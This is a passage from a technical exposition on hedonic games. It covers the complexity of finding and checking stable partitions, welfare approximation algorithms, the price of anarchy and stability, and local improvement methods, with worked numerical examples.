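Without symmetry, a stable partition may not exist. Gairing and Savani credit Ballester with proving that, for games written as individually rational lists, deciding whether a Nash stable, individually stable or core stable partition exists is *NP-complete*, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution can be checked quickly. They credit Sung and Dimitrov with showing that the same three questions are NP-hard for additively separable games. Later work found that contractual Nash stability is just as hard.

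Such proofs usually build a game from pieces that are unstable on their own. Peters and Elkind's version translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x or not-y or z".

Each clause becomes a ring of nine agents with the same preferences as the ring of five above. Nine is odd, so the ring has no stable partition by itself. Three evenly spaced agents in the ring each have one friend outside it, whom they like best, and these friends represent the clause's three terms. If one of the friends accepts the ring agent who likes it best, the other eight agents in the ring can settle into four pairs.

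Other agents keep the terms consistent. Each variable has two agents for "x", two for "not-x" and two helpers. The first four would rather be with a helper than with a clause, but the helpers have room for only two. In a stable partition the helpers take both "x" agents or both "not-x" agents, leaving the other two free for clauses. If one agent of each kind went to a clause, two agents would be better off leaving to form a pair. A stable partition therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for whether a game has a stable partition would solve 3SAT, which is NP-complete.

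No agent in this construction has more than three friends. Peters and Elkind conclude that the question is hard whenever agents can rank pairs in any way they like and are sufficiently averse to groups that contain enemies. Most ways of writing preferences allow both, and checking this for each format was enough to prove hardness for additively separable and fractional games, games where an agent judges a group by its median member, and several others.

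This explanation also suggests that games are easier when agents can express only a few degrees of liking, because they then cannot rank pairs freely and the construction fails. *Single-Deviation Stability* cites results that support this. In an additively separable game where only one positive value or only one negative value occurs, and none is 0, individually stable and contractually Nash stable partitions always exist. Friend-seeking and enemy-averse games, which have one value for friends and one for enemies, always have core stable partitions as well. A planner who asks people only to label others as friends or enemies therefore saves them effort and also avoids some of the cases in which no partition is stable.

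The core is harder still. Woeginger proved that deciding whether a core stable partition exists in an additively separable game is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that most researchers believe is strictly harder than NP. The problem is hard because a program has to search for a partition and, for each candidate, search all possible groups for one that would leave. Hanaka and Lampis (2024), in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*, note that the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete when values are symmetric and bounded and each agent cares about only a few others.

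### Checking a given partition

It is easy to check whether a partition is stable against moves by one agent. For each agent, the program adds up the agent's values for the members of every coalition and compares the totals. With 1,000 agents, this takes one pass through 999,000 numbers, which takes a fraction of a second. Checking whether coalition members would veto a move uses the same numbers, but looks at the members' values for the moving agent.

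For the core there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups that might leave, and no known method avoids a search that can grow exponentially. Hanaka and Lampis demonstrate this with a small game based on the *partition problem*, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two halves with equal sums. Take the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 18. Each number is an agent. There are also two organisers, x and y, each with a companion. All values are symmetric:

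- x and its companion: 27
- y and its companion: 9
- x and y: 18.1
- x and the agent for number k: k + 0.1
- y and the agent for number k: −k
- all other pairs: 0

In the partition we are checking, the organisers are with their companions and the number agents are alone. Suppose x and y try to leave with some of the number agents. Each number agent gains 0.1. Organiser x needs more than 27, so the chosen numbers must add up to at least 9. Organiser y needs more than 9, so they must add up to at most 9. The group leaves only if the numbers add up to exactly 9, as 4 and 5 do. Checking this is easy with four numbers, but with hundreds of very large ones, checking the partition means solving an NP-complete problem.

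Checking core stability is therefore *coNP-complete*: a group that wants to leave is quick proof of instability, but there is generally no quick proof that no such group exists. The example's structure is very simple, with every relation involving x or y. Hanaka and Lampis show that checking becomes easy if the relations form a tree. Checking is also coNP-complete in games where agents care about their friends' satisfaction as well as their own. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completes the proof for all three degrees of altruism that researchers have defined.

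One compromise is to rule out only small breakaway groups, since large groups of people or robots are less likely to coordinate a departure. A partition is *k-core stable* if no group of up to k agents would all gain by leaving. With 1,000 agents there are about 167 million groups of up to three, which a computer can check in seconds. At a billion groups a second, checking groups of four takes about 41 seconds, well within the five-minute limit, but checking groups of five takes more than two hours. Hanaka and Lampis give evidence that no method does fundamentally better as k grows. Deciding whether a k-core stable partition exists is also NP-complete for every k from 3 upwards.

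### Games with a simple structure

In a large system, most agents give most others a value of 0. The values form a network in which two agents are linked if at least one gives the other a nonzero value. The two features of this network that matter are its *degree* Δ, the largest number of links any agent has, and its *treewidth* t, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. The treewidth is 1 for a tree and n − 1 when every agent is linked to every other.

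*Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited* (Hanaka and Lampis, 2022) gives an algorithm that decides whether a Nash stable partition exists, and finds one if so. Its running time is polynomial in the number of agents but grows as (Δt)^O(Δt). The algorithm labels coalitions with about tΔ names, which are enough for any number of agents because each agent only needs to tell apart the coalitions near it in the network, so distant coalitions can share a name. It then works through the network piece by piece.

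The paper also corrects an earlier algorithm by Peters, whose claimed running time is impossible under a standard assumption. That algorithm used only local information to determine which of an agent's neighbours were in the same coalition, but two neighbours may be connected only through agents far away.

Both t and Δ have to be small. If we ignore the constant in the exponent, a network with Δ = 3 and t = 2 gives 6⁶ = 46,656, which is manageable, but one with Δ = 10 and t = 3 gives 30³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁴⁴. Low treewidth alone is not enough, because deciding Nash stability is NP-hard even on a star, where one central agent is linked to all the others. For the core, the best algorithm is doubly exponential in t and Δ, and Hanaka and Lampis show in their 2024 paper that this is probably unavoidable. Except for chains and other very thin networks, these results are more useful for explaining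 why the problem is hard than for solving it in practice.

Another restriction limits which groups can form. *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016) studies games where a coalition must be connected in a communication network, such as cities on a pipeline. In one example, a left-wing and a right-wing party can only cooperate through a centrist party. The left values the centre at 1 and the right at −2. The centre values the left at 2 and the right at 0, and the right values the centre at 2 and the left at 0. If the left and centre govern together, the right wants to join them, but then the left leaves. If the left is alone, the centre wants to join it. No partition is therefore Nash stable, but if the left can veto new members, the coalition of left and centre is individually stable.

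Igarashi and Elkind prove that if the communication network has no cycles, an individually stable partition exists for any preferences and can be found in polynomial time. Their algorithm picks one agent as the root and works upwards from the outermost agents. Each agent chooses whether to stay alone or join the coalition of an agent just below it that will accept it. Then agents just below the new coalition may join if they want to and every member agrees. Hedonic games with unrestricted communication have no comparable guarantee.

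Other stability requirements benefit less from a network without cycles. Demange showed earlier that a core stable partition always exists on such a network, but finding one is NP-hard even on a star. On a path, a single line of agents, both core stable and Nash stable partitions can be found quickly whenever they exist. If the network has a cycle, even an individually stable partition may not exist.

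### Groups of at most three

Core stability is easier to achieve when groups are small. Levinger, Hazon and colleagues (2024), in *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size*, consider travellers who share cars. Friendship is mutual, and each traveller values a car by the number of friends in it. If cars hold at most three people, a core stable partition always exists, and a simple procedure finds one.

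Everyone starts alone. The procedure looks for a pair or trio whose members would all gain by leaving their present coalitions, forms that group, and repeats. Whenever the new group is a trio of mutual friends, the procedure sets it aside for good, because its members already have the most they can get. To see that this ends, consider who might join a new group:

- If all its members were alone, welfare rises by at least 2.
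- If one member leaves a friend behind and the other two were alone, welfare also rises by at least 2.
- If two members each leave a friend behind and the third was alone, all three must be mutual friends, since the first two need two friends each to gain. Welfare rises by 2.
- If all three leave a friend behind, they must again be mutual friends. Welfare stays at the same level, but the procedure sets the trio aside.

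Welfare is at most twice the number of friendships, and there are at most n/3 trios. With 1,000 people and 5,000 friendships, the procedure therefore stops after forming at most 5,333 new groups.

The guarantee no longer holds if friendships can have different strengths, because the core may then be empty even when groups are limited to three agents. Levinger and colleagues give an example with nine agents, which they verified by checking every partition by computer. They also prove that deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-hard for any size limit of three or more.

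Levinger, Azaria and Hazon leave open whether a core stable partition always exists when friendships have equal strength and groups can be larger than three. They tried random improvement with a group size limit of five on more than 100 million random networks of 30 agents. It found a core stable partition every time and had to restart in only 33 cases. Failures therefore seem rare in random networks, but games with an empty core tend to be carefully built, so random sampling is a poor way to find them. *Socially Aware Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size*, an earlier version of the work, also considers partitions that are only approximately core stable for groups larger than three.

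### What happens in a typical game

Hardness proofs concern worst-case games. To study typical ones, Bullinger and Kraiczy draw every value in an additively separable game independently at random and ask how likely a stable partition is to exist as the number of agents grows.

Contractual Nash stability is almost always possible, whatever the distribution of the values. If positive values occur at all, the grand coalition is very likely to be stable, because each agent is liked by someone who will veto their departure. For 20 agents with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the chance that some agent is liked by nobody is about 1 in 26,000. But about half of the agents would still rather be alone, since by symmetry each has an even chance of a utility below 0 in the grand coalition.

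For the same distribution, Bullinger and Kraiczy have a fast algorithm that almost always finds a more sensible partition. The partition is individually stable and contractually Nash stable, and no agent is worse off than it would be alone. The algorithm divides the agents into 20 sets and, within each set, builds small groups whose members all value each other at 0.5 or more. It then merges one small group from each set into a larger coalition and distributes the leftover agents. For a million agents, the small groups have 3 members and the final coalitions have 60 or 61.

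The high values inside the small groups keep every agent's utility above 0. Merging the groups makes the vetoes effective, because a random outsider has only a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of being welcome to all 60 members of a coalition. Agents may still prefer another coalition, but no coalition they prefer will accept them. The guarantee holds in the limit of very many agents, and the proof gives no figure for, say, a thousand.

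Without vetoes, the probability that a game of this kind has a Nash stable partition instead tends to 0 as the number of agents grows. A rough count makes this plausible. Suppose there are k coalitions of similar size. Each agent has about a 1/k chance of liking its own coalition best, so the chance that all n agents do is about 1/kⁿ. There are about kⁿ/k! such partitions, so the expected number of stable ones is about 1/k!, which is tiny when k is large. When k is small, too many agents want to be alone for the partition to be stable. Each agent has about a 1/2ᵏ chance of disliking all k coalitions, so with 1,000 agents and five coalitions, about 31 would rather be alone.

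The answer changes again if values have a small positive bias. For example, values that range from −0.8 to 1 have an average of 0.1. With 1,000 agents, utilities in the grand coalition average about 100 with a standard deviation of about 16, so almost certainly no agent has a utility below 0. The grand coalition is then Nash stable, because an agent's only alternative is to be alone, but it is useless to a planner who needs several teams.

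Independent values are a pessimistic assumption for people, because their liking is often mutual and the potential argument relies on mutual liking. Real groups probably lie somewhere between the random games and the symmetric ones. The choice is easier for robots, since a designer can pick utilities that have a potential function and then require Nash stability. When preferences come from people, individual stability is usually the more realistic target. It respects everyone's right to leave, and although a suitable partition may not exist, a program can quickly check whether it has found one.

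The table compares the stability requirements for additively separable games without size limits. "Easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The random games have values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Requirement | Always exists? | Always exists if symmetric? | Deciding or finding, in general | Finding one if symmetric | Checking a partition | Exists in large random games? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
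| Individually rational | yes | yes | easy (everyone alone) | easy | easy | always |
| Contractually individually stable | yes | yes | easy | easy | easy | always |
| Contractually Nash stable | no | yes | NP-complete | easy | easy | almost always |
| Individually stable | no | yes | NP-complete | PLS-complete | easy | almost always |
| Nash stable | no | yes | NP-complete | PLS-complete | easy | almost never |
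| Core stable | no | no | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide | coNP-complete | not analysed |

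## Getting high welfare with a guarantee

Because a stable partition can have low welfare, a planner who can assign agents to groups directly may aim for welfare first.

No known fast algorithm always finds the best partition, but some have a proved *approximation ratio*. An algorithm with ratio c always returns a partition with at least 1/c of the highest possible welfare, so a ratio of 2 guarantees half. The 95% threshold of Adams's group corresponds to a ratio of about 1.05, although it applies to percent utility. Proved ratios for hedonic games are rarely close to 1.05.

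### Why the best partition is hard to find or recognise

Aziz and colleagues prove that maximising welfare in additively separable games is strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays hard when all the numbers are small. It is hard even when every value is 1 or −1. Small whole numbers limit the number of improving moves, but they don't make the best partition easy to find.

Maximising the utility of the worst-off agent is also strongly NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of assigning jobs of different lengths to machines so that the least busy machine has as much work as possible. Each machine and each job becomes an agent. The machines dislike each other so much that they must be in separate coalitions, and a machine's utility is the total length of the jobs in its coalition. A partition that maximises the utility of the worst-off agent therefore gives an optimal schedule.

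Serial dictatorship quickly finds a Pareto optimal partition, but Aziz and colleagues prove that checking whether a given partition is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, even when values are symmetric and never 0. Their proof uses *exact cover*, the problem of choosing sets from a list of three-element sets so that every element is in exactly one chosen set. In the game they build, the elements start in one large coalition. The only way to make someone better off and nobody worse off is to split that coalition into groups of three that match sets on the list, so an improvement exists exactly when the exact cover problem has a solution.

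Finding a Pareto optimal partition can be easier than checking whether a given partition is Pareto optimal, because serial dictatorship only produces partitions that come with a proof. Switching to any other partition would make one of the dictators worse off. A partition from another source doesn't come with this proof.

Bullinger shows that finding a partition that is both Pareto optimal and individually rational is NP-hard in symmetric games. Starting with everyone alone and repeatedly making changes that help someone and hurt nobody would lead to such a partition and avoid the lopsided results of serial dictatorship, but finding the next such change is also NP-hard in these games.

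### Almost no guarantee in the worst case

*Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar, 2025) proves that, for any fixed ε above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee welfare within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Flammini and colleagues had already proved this result for enemy-averse games, where an enemy is worth −n. The new proof uses only the values 1, 0 and one fixed negative number, such as −1, so the result doesn't depend on extreme dislikes.

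The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest *clique* in a network, where a clique is a set of people who are all linked to each other. This problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest, where n is the number of people. The proof turns the network into a game by making each person an agent. Linked people value each other at 0, and unlinked people value each other at −1. The proof then adds one more agent, the host. The host and each person value each other at 1.

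Only the host's coalition can have positive welfare. If the host is with a clique of m guests, welfare is 2m, because the host gets m and each guest gets 1. If two guests are unlinked, removing one of them lowers welfare by 2 through the host and raises it by at least 2 through the unlinked pair, so welfare does not fall. Repeating this leaves the host with a clique. For example, if the network is a ring of five people and all five are guests, five pairs are unlinked and welfare is 10 − 10 = 0. If three guests then leave and two neighbours remain with the host, welfare is 4, the highest possible.

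Given any partition with welfare W, we can therefore quickly find a clique of at least W/2 people. An algorithm with a good approximation ratio for welfare would find large cliques with the same ratio, which is impossible unless P = NP.

For 1,000 agents, n^0.9 is about 501 and n^0.99 is about 933. If the best partition had a welfare of 50,000, a ratio of 501 would guarantee a welfare of only about 100, and the theorem rules out even that as a general guarantee. But the theorem describes how the ratio grows with n, so it does not show what is possible for exactly 1,000 agents.

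Pairing agents up comes close to this limit. A *maximum-weight matching* is the set of non-overlapping pairs with the highest total value, and fast algorithms for finding one are well known. To see what it guarantees, imagine a round-robin tournament among 1,000 agents. It has 999 rounds, everyone plays once in each round, and every pair meets exactly once. The pairs that share a coalition in the best partition are spread over these rounds, so in some round they are worth at least 1/999 of the best welfare. Pairs in the same round don't overlap, so the maximum-weight matching is worth at least as much as those pairs. Bullinger and colleagues credit Bullinger and Romen with the general ratio of n for n agents.

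The same argument gives a much better guarantee when groups are small. If coalitions can have at most four members, a tournament within each one takes at most three rounds, so pairing achieves at least a third of the best welfare. With at most five members, pairing achieves at least a fifth.

### When all values sum to at least zero

Bullinger and colleagues find a better ratio for games in which the values of all pairs add up to at least 0, which means the grand coalition's welfare is not negative. The four-agent game qualifies, with a welfare of 4. Friend-seeking games also qualify if everyone has a friend. A symmetric enemy-averse game with 1,000 agents qualifies only if at most 499 of its 499,500 pairs are enemies.

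For these games there is a randomised algorithm with an expected ratio of O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n. It relies on *correlation clustering*, where keeping apart two items that don't belong together counts as a success. The argument has five steps:

1. Define the *correlation welfare* of a partition as the total value of the pairs in the same coalition minus the total value of the pairs in different coalitions. Separating a pair with value −4 therefore adds 4.
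2. Let V be the welfare of the grand coalition. In a symmetric game, the welfare of any partition is its correlation welfare plus V/2. For {a,b}, {c,d} in the four-agent game, correlation welfare is 6 + 4 = 10, V/2 is 2, and welfare is 12. The same partition is therefore best by both measures.
3. If V is at least 0, a partition with 1/c of the best correlation welfare also has at least 1/c of the best welfare. This is because adding the same non-negative amount to both numbers cannot lower the ratio between them.
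4. Using only two coalitions loses at most half of the best welfare. Take the best partition and toss a coin for each of its coalitions to decide which of two large groups it joins. Pairs that were together stay together, and pairs that were apart end up together half the time. If W is the best welfare, the pairs that were apart contribute V − W in total, so the expected result is W + (V − W)/2, which is at least W/2.
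5. An algorithm by Charikar and Wirth finds a division into two coalitions whose correlation welfare is within a factor of O(log n) of the best such division. By steps 3 and 4, its welfare is within O(log n) of the best partition of any kind.

Step 3 fails when V is negative. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value each other at 1, agents 1 and 3 at −9, and agents 2 and 3 at 0. Leaving everyone alone has a correlation welfare of 8, which is 80% of the maximum of 10, but a welfare of 0, while pairing 1 with 2 has a welfare of 2. The correlation welfare is high mostly because agents 1 and 3 are separated, which is easy to do.

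The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so after the doubling in step 4 the ratio is about 14 times an unspecified constant. The result also has only two coalitions, so it is little use to a planner who needs fifty teams. For friend-seeking games, Elkind and colleagues cite a better algorithm, whose ratio approaches 4 as the number of agents grows.

### When conflicts are random

In an enemy-averse game, the best partition never puts two enemies together, since one of them could leave and raise welfare. Every coalition in it is therefore a clique of friends, and if the largest clique has t members, welfare is at most n(t − 1). In the worst case, large cliques can be hard to find. This is less of a problem in random networks, and Bullinger and colleagues show that greedy algorithms do well in two random-network models.

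In the simpler model, any two agents are friends with the same probability q, independently of other pairs. The algorithm starts a group with any agent and keeps adding agents who are friends with everyone already in it. When nobody else fits, it starts another group. It stops when a new group has fewer than about half of log n members (base 1/q), and leaves each remaining agent on its own. With 1,000 agents and q = 0.5, the threshold is five members. The largest group of mutual friends also grows in proportion to log n, so the approximation ratio is constant. The paper roughly estimates this ratio at 16 for large n, using loose bounds on both sides.

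The other model represents teams in which each role, such as designer or engineer, should occur at most once. People with the same role are always enemies, and people with different roles are enemies with probability p. The results require that the k roles have similar numbers of people and that k grows more slowly than n/log n.

If p is at most about 1/k, the same greedy method fills nearly complete teams. For equally common roles, it achieves close to 1 − 1/k of the best welfare, which is 80% with five roles. If p stays constant as k grows, full teams become too rare, so the algorithm divides the roles into sets of about 1/p each and builds small teams within each set. With 11 roles and p = 1/3, it uses three sets of three roles and one set of two. This gives a ratio of O(log n), because the teams have a fixed size while the largest clique can grow with log n.

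Both models assume that conflicts are independent, but in real organisations they tend to follow departments or old disputes. These ratios are therefore evidence that typical cases are easier than the worst case, but they don't guarantee the same result for a particular workforce.

### Pairing agents when utilities are averages

Matching gives a much stronger guarantee in fractional games, where an agent's utility is the sum of its values for the other members of its coalition, divided by the coalition's size. If two agents value each other at w, each gets w/2 as a pair, so their welfare is w. A coalition of m agents whose pairs have a total value of T has welfare 2T/m, so a large coalition gains less from having many pairs.

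Suppose that a program repeatedly takes the most valuable pair of agents who are both still free, until no pair with a positive value is left. Compare the result with the best partition:

- Every pair with a positive value in the best partition shares a member with a chosen pair that is worth at least as much. Otherwise the program would have chosen it.
- Assign the value of each such pair to that shared member. In a coalition of m agents, a member belongs to m − 1 pairs, so it receives at most (m − 1)w, where w is the value of its chosen pair.
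- Since the coalition's welfare is 2T/m, this member accounts for at most 2w(m − 1)/m of it, which is less than 2w.
- Each chosen pair has two members, who together account for less than 4w of the best welfare. The pair itself yields w.

The greedy pairing therefore has a ratio of 4. A maximum-weight matching has at least as much welfare, so it has the same guarantee. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues prove this with a similar argument in *Welfare Maximization in Fractional Hedonic Games*. If values are not symmetric, a planner can replace the two values in each pair with their average without changing the welfare of any partition.

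The greedy version is useful for very large groups. Using the running time from Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, and ignoring constant factors, finding a maximum-weight matching of 1,000 agents takes about half a second at a billion steps a second. For 10,000 agents who all have values for each other, it takes over eight minutes, past the five-minute limit. Greedy pairing only has to sort about 50 million pairs, which takes seconds.

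If all values are 0 or 1, the ratio improves to 2. The algorithm finds a matching with as many pairs as possible. If u and v are a pair, two unmatched agents x and y cannot be friends of u and v respectively, because replacing the pair with u–x and v–y would make the matching larger. The unmatched agents therefore have few links to the matched ones, and no coalition can have more than twice the welfare of the pairs inside it. Finding the best partition is still NP-hard, because doing so would also determine whether a network can be divided entirely into triangles.

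The ratio of 2 comes from groups of mutual friends. Ten mutual friends have a welfare of 9 together and 5 as pairs, and the ratio approaches 2 as the group grows. Matching has a good guarantee, but it is a poor clustering method unless later moves merge the pairs, because it breaks up the tight communities that have high welfare under the fractional formula.

### Why groups of two and three are enough for some games

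In modified fractional games, where an agent's utility is its average value for the other members of its coalition, pairs, trios and single agents are enough to reach the highest welfare. Any coalition of four or more can be split at random into pairs, with one trio if the number is odd. Each agent's new partners are a random sample of the other members, so its expected utility stays the same. Expected welfare is therefore unchanged, and at least one split must be as good as the original coalition. Trios are necessary because three agents who all value each other at 1 have a total welfare of 3 together, but only 2 if one is left out.

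A maximum-weight matching gets at least two thirds of the best welfare, because the most valuable pair in any trio has at least two thirds of the trio's welfare, and the other coalitions in the best partition are already pairs or single agents.

Another algorithm by Bullinger has a ratio of 2, but its partition is also Pareto optimal and individually rational. It takes the highest remaining value, covers as many agents as it can with pairs and trios whose members all have that value for each other, and repeats with whoever is left. This can miss much better partitions. In a chain of four agents whose links are worth 1, 1.01 and 1, the algorithm takes the middle pair and gets 2.02, while the two outer pairs would give 4. When all values are 0 or 1 and symmetric, its partition has the highest possible welfare, one of the few cases in which a fast algorithm achieves this.

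### Nash welfare and the worst-off agent

Maximising the sum of utilities can mean sacrificing a few agents, while egalitarian welfare measures only the worst-off agent's utility. *Nash welfare* is a compromise between the two. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) defines it as the geometric mean of the utilities, which for n agents is the n-th root of their product. Utilities of 1, 5 and 9 have a higher sum than 4, 4 and 4 but a lower Nash welfare, about 3.6 instead of 4.

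Nash welfare makes sense only if no utility is negative, and it is 0 if anyone's utility is 0. It removes an incentive to exaggerate. If an agent multiplies all its values by ten, the Nash welfare of every partition is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking of partitions doesn't change. Under the ordinary sum, that agent's values would count ten times as much.

The table lists the proved ratios for both objectives.

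| Objective | Game | Ratio | For 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | Enemy-averse | n − 1 | 999 |
| Nash welfare | Friend-seeking, symmetric | 2n | 2,000 |
| Worst-off agent | Enemy-averse | n − 1 | 999 |
| Worst-off agent | Friend-seeking, everyone has two or more friends | 2 − 6/(n + 3) | 1.994 |
| Worst-off agent | Friend-seeking, someone has only one friend | n/2 | 500 |
| Worst-off agent | Friend-seeking, symmetric | 2 − 4/(n + 2) | 1.996 |
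| Worst-off agent | Fractional, symmetric, values 0 or 1 | 3 | 3 |

One method gives both results for enemy-averse games. A known algorithm tests whether pairs and trios of mutual friends can cover all the agents. If they can, everyone gets at least 1, and nobody can get more than n − 1. If they can't, every acceptable partition leaves somebody alone, so the best possible value is 0. If coalitions can have at most s members, nobody can get more than s − 1, and Pagano and Schlenga show that the ratio for Nash welfare falls from n − 1 to s − 1. For 1,000 agents in teams of up to five, the ratio is 4 instead of 999.

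Elkind and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can do much better for the worst-off agent in an enemy-averse game, since a ratio of n^(1−ε) is impossible unless P = NP. The known limit for Nash welfare is much weaker. Pagano and Schlenga show that a ratio below 1.0000759 is NP-hard to achieve in general additively separable games, which leaves a large gap between this limit and what known algorithms guarantee.

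Their algorithm for friend-seeking games also starts with pairs and trios, but these need not include every agent, because friend-seeking agents tolerate enemies. The leftover agents and some members of pairs then join other coalitions if they gain by doing so. The algorithm forbids moves that leave any agent with a utility of 0.

In a symmetric game, any partition with positive Nash welfare is also contractually Nash stable, however far its welfare is from the optimum. Every agent has utility above 0, so it likes some member of its coalition, and that member likes it back and would veto its departure. No agent is worse off than it would be alone, which isn't true of some other contractually Nash stable partitions.

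The partition can still fail individual stability. Suppose a, b and c are mutual friends, b is also friends with d, and the agents are enemy-averse. The partition {a,c}, {b,d} has the highest Nash welfare. But b would rather join a and c, who would welcome b, leaving d alone.

To raise the utility of the worst-off agent in a friend-seeking game, Elkind and colleagues put every agent with all of its friends, so each connected part of the friendship network becomes one coalition. An agent with f friends then has a utility above f − 1, and no partition can give it more than f. The ratio of the best possible utility to the achieved utility is therefore below 2 if everyone has at least two friends. An agent with a single friend in a coalition of 1,000 gets only 1 − 0.998 = 0.002, when it might have had 1, which gives the ratio of 500.

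Randomising between two partitions brings the ratio back below 2, but only for each agent's expected utility, and some agents may be alone after the draw. In symmetric games, a more careful algorithm avoids this by first putting each agent who has only one friend in a small group around that friend.

A ratio near 2 is less impressive here than it seems, because if the friendship network is connected, putting everyone with their friends produces the grand coalition. This single group scores well because friend-seeking agents are barely bothered by enemies, but it is no use to a planner who wants several groups.

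### What stability costs

If agents choose their own coalitions, the planner needs to know how low welfare can be in a stable partition. The *price of anarchy* is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst stable partition. The *price of stability* uses the best stable partition instead. In the four-agent game, the Nash stable partitions have welfare 12, 8 and 4, so the price of anarchy is 3 and the price of stability is 1.

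In symmetric additively separable games, the price of stability for Nash stable partitions is 1 because, by the potential argument, the partition with the highest welfare is Nash stable. The price of anarchy is unbounded. If, in the four-agent game, the value of a and b, and of c and d, rises from 3 to 1,000, and both negative values fall from −4 to −1,000, the partition {a,c}, {b,d} is still Nash stable with a welfare of 8, since a would get 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 by joining b and d. The best welfare is now 4,000, so the price of anarchy is at least 500, and larger numbers would raise it further.

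A price of stability of 1 means that a planner doesn't have to give up welfare for stability, but it doesn't help to find the best partition. In other games, even the best stable partition has low welfare. For example, the price of stability for core stable partitions is almost n in the common-utility example of Caskurlu and Kizilkaya. A bound on the price of anarchy is more useful because it applies to every stable partition, however the agents reach it. The 50% guarantee of GRAPE, a method for robots covered in a later section, is such a bound.

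### Groups of fixed sizes

Fixed group sizes can also limit the price of anarchy. *Hedonic Games with Fixed-Size Coalitions*, by Bilò, Monaco and Moscardelli, uses the example of a conference dinner with k tables, each with a fixed number of seats, all filled. Values are symmetric and never negative. Guests can only swap places, and a seating plan is *swap stable* if no two guests can swap so that one gains and the other does not lose.

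Suppose friends are worth 1, everyone else is worth 0, and each guest has at least one friend at the dinner. The price of anarchy is then at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of tables, not the number of seats at each. The main step in the proof is that, in a swap stable plan, the number of friendships between any two tables is at most their combined welfare. Each table is in k − 1 pairs, so if total welfare is W, at most (k − 1)W friendships run between tables. Even a plan that satisfied every friendship would therefore have welfare of at most W + 2(k − 1)W = (2k − 1)W.

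The bound is tight. For example, suppose 1,000 guests share one table with 998 seats and two tables with a single seat, so k = 3. Two popular guests are friends with everybody, and the others form 499 couples who are friends only with their partner and the two popular guests. If the popular guests have the single seats, everyone at the large table has one friend there, and welfare is 998. Nobody at the large table will swap into a single seat, because they would have no friends there. If one couple had the single seats instead, welfare would be 4,982, almost five times as much.

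The price of anarchy can be unlimited if even one guest has no friends, if friendships have different strengths, or if guests swap only when both gain. For an example of the last case, suppose a popular guest sits alone while two friends of theirs, who are not friends with each other, share a table for two. Either of the two could swap with the popular guest without losing anything, but neither would gain, so no one swaps and welfare stays at 0.

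A planner can also use swaps as an algorithm. When values are 0 or 1, each improving swap raises welfare by at least 2, so the search takes at most 499,500 swaps for 1,000 agents, and the result has a ratio of 2k − 1 if everyone has a friend. Bilò and colleagues improve this ratio by making any swap that raises a different score, which weights each group's welfare by its size. If the smallest group has s members, with s at least 2, the ratio is 1 + (k − 1)s/(s − 1). For ten teams of 100, this is about 10.1 instead of 19.

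When values can be any size, the ratio grows to O(k²). The algorithm fills the largest group with agents who value each other highly, using a known method for finding dense parts of a network, and distributes the others in any way that fits. The largest group has at least about 1/k of the best possible welfare for a group of its size, and the best partition has at most k times that best possible welfare. The guarantee is therefore weak when there are many groups, and Bilò and colleagues show that this is partly unavoidable. If the number of groups can grow with n, no fast algorithm has a constant ratio, even when all values are 0 or 1. This result assumes that 3SAT takes exponential time to solve.

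## Improving a partition one agent at a time

Most of the algorithms with proved ratios build a partition once and stop, even if some agents would gain by moving. A planner with time left can let them move. On a single computer, the program runs this loop:

1. Start from some partition, such as everyone alone.
2. Pick an agent and work out its utility in its present coalition, in each other coalition and alone.
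3. If it would gain somewhere else, move it there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no agent would gain by moving.

If the loop ends, the partition is Nash stable. To aim for individual stability instead, the program also checks in step 3 that nobody in the new coalition would be worse off.

### Keeping each move cheap

In an additively separable game where each of 1,000 agents has a value for every other agent, checking every agent once means reading 999,000 values. Repeating this after every move would mostly recompute sums that have not changed. A faster program keeps a table of each agent's total value for each coalition. When an agent moves from coalition C to coalition D, the program subtracts every other agent's value for the mover from that agent's total for C and adds it to their total for D, which takes 1,998 updates. With 50 coalitions, the table has 50,000 entries, and finding an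 agent's best option means comparing 50 of them.

If values are small whole numbers, even the worst case is manageable. With values between −10 and 10, 1,000 agents who value each other equally make at most 4,995,000 moves, as an earlier section showed. At a billion steps a second, updating the table for all these moves takes about ten seconds, not counting the search for the next mover.

The work shrinks further if each agent cares about only ten others. Step 2 then reads only ten numbers, because a coalition with none of those ten is worth 0, the same as being alone. A move can change the plans only of agents that care about the mover, so after each move the program adds only those agents to its queue of agents to check.

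In fractional games, the queue can miss an agent that could gain by moving, because each move changes the size of two coalitions and therefore the average for every agent that is in one of them or might join. The program can still store sums and divide by coalition size when comparing, but it has to check every agent once more before it stops.

### Where to start and who goes first

When everyone starts alone in the four-agent game, the moves can end at a welfare of 12 or 8, as an earlier section showed. They end at 8 only if some agent makes an improving move that isn't its best, such as a joining c. If every agent that moves takes its best option, the moves always end at 12, whoever goes first, because a and b are each other's favourites and so are c and d.

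From other starting points, the order matters even if every agent takes its best option. Take {a,b,c}, {d}, the partition that serial dictatorship produced. Three agents want to move, and whichever goes first settles the outcome:

| First mover | Best option | Final partition | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | join d | {a,c}, {b,d} | 8 |
| c | join d | {a,b}, {c,d} | 12 |
| d | join the other three | {a,b,c,d} | 4 |

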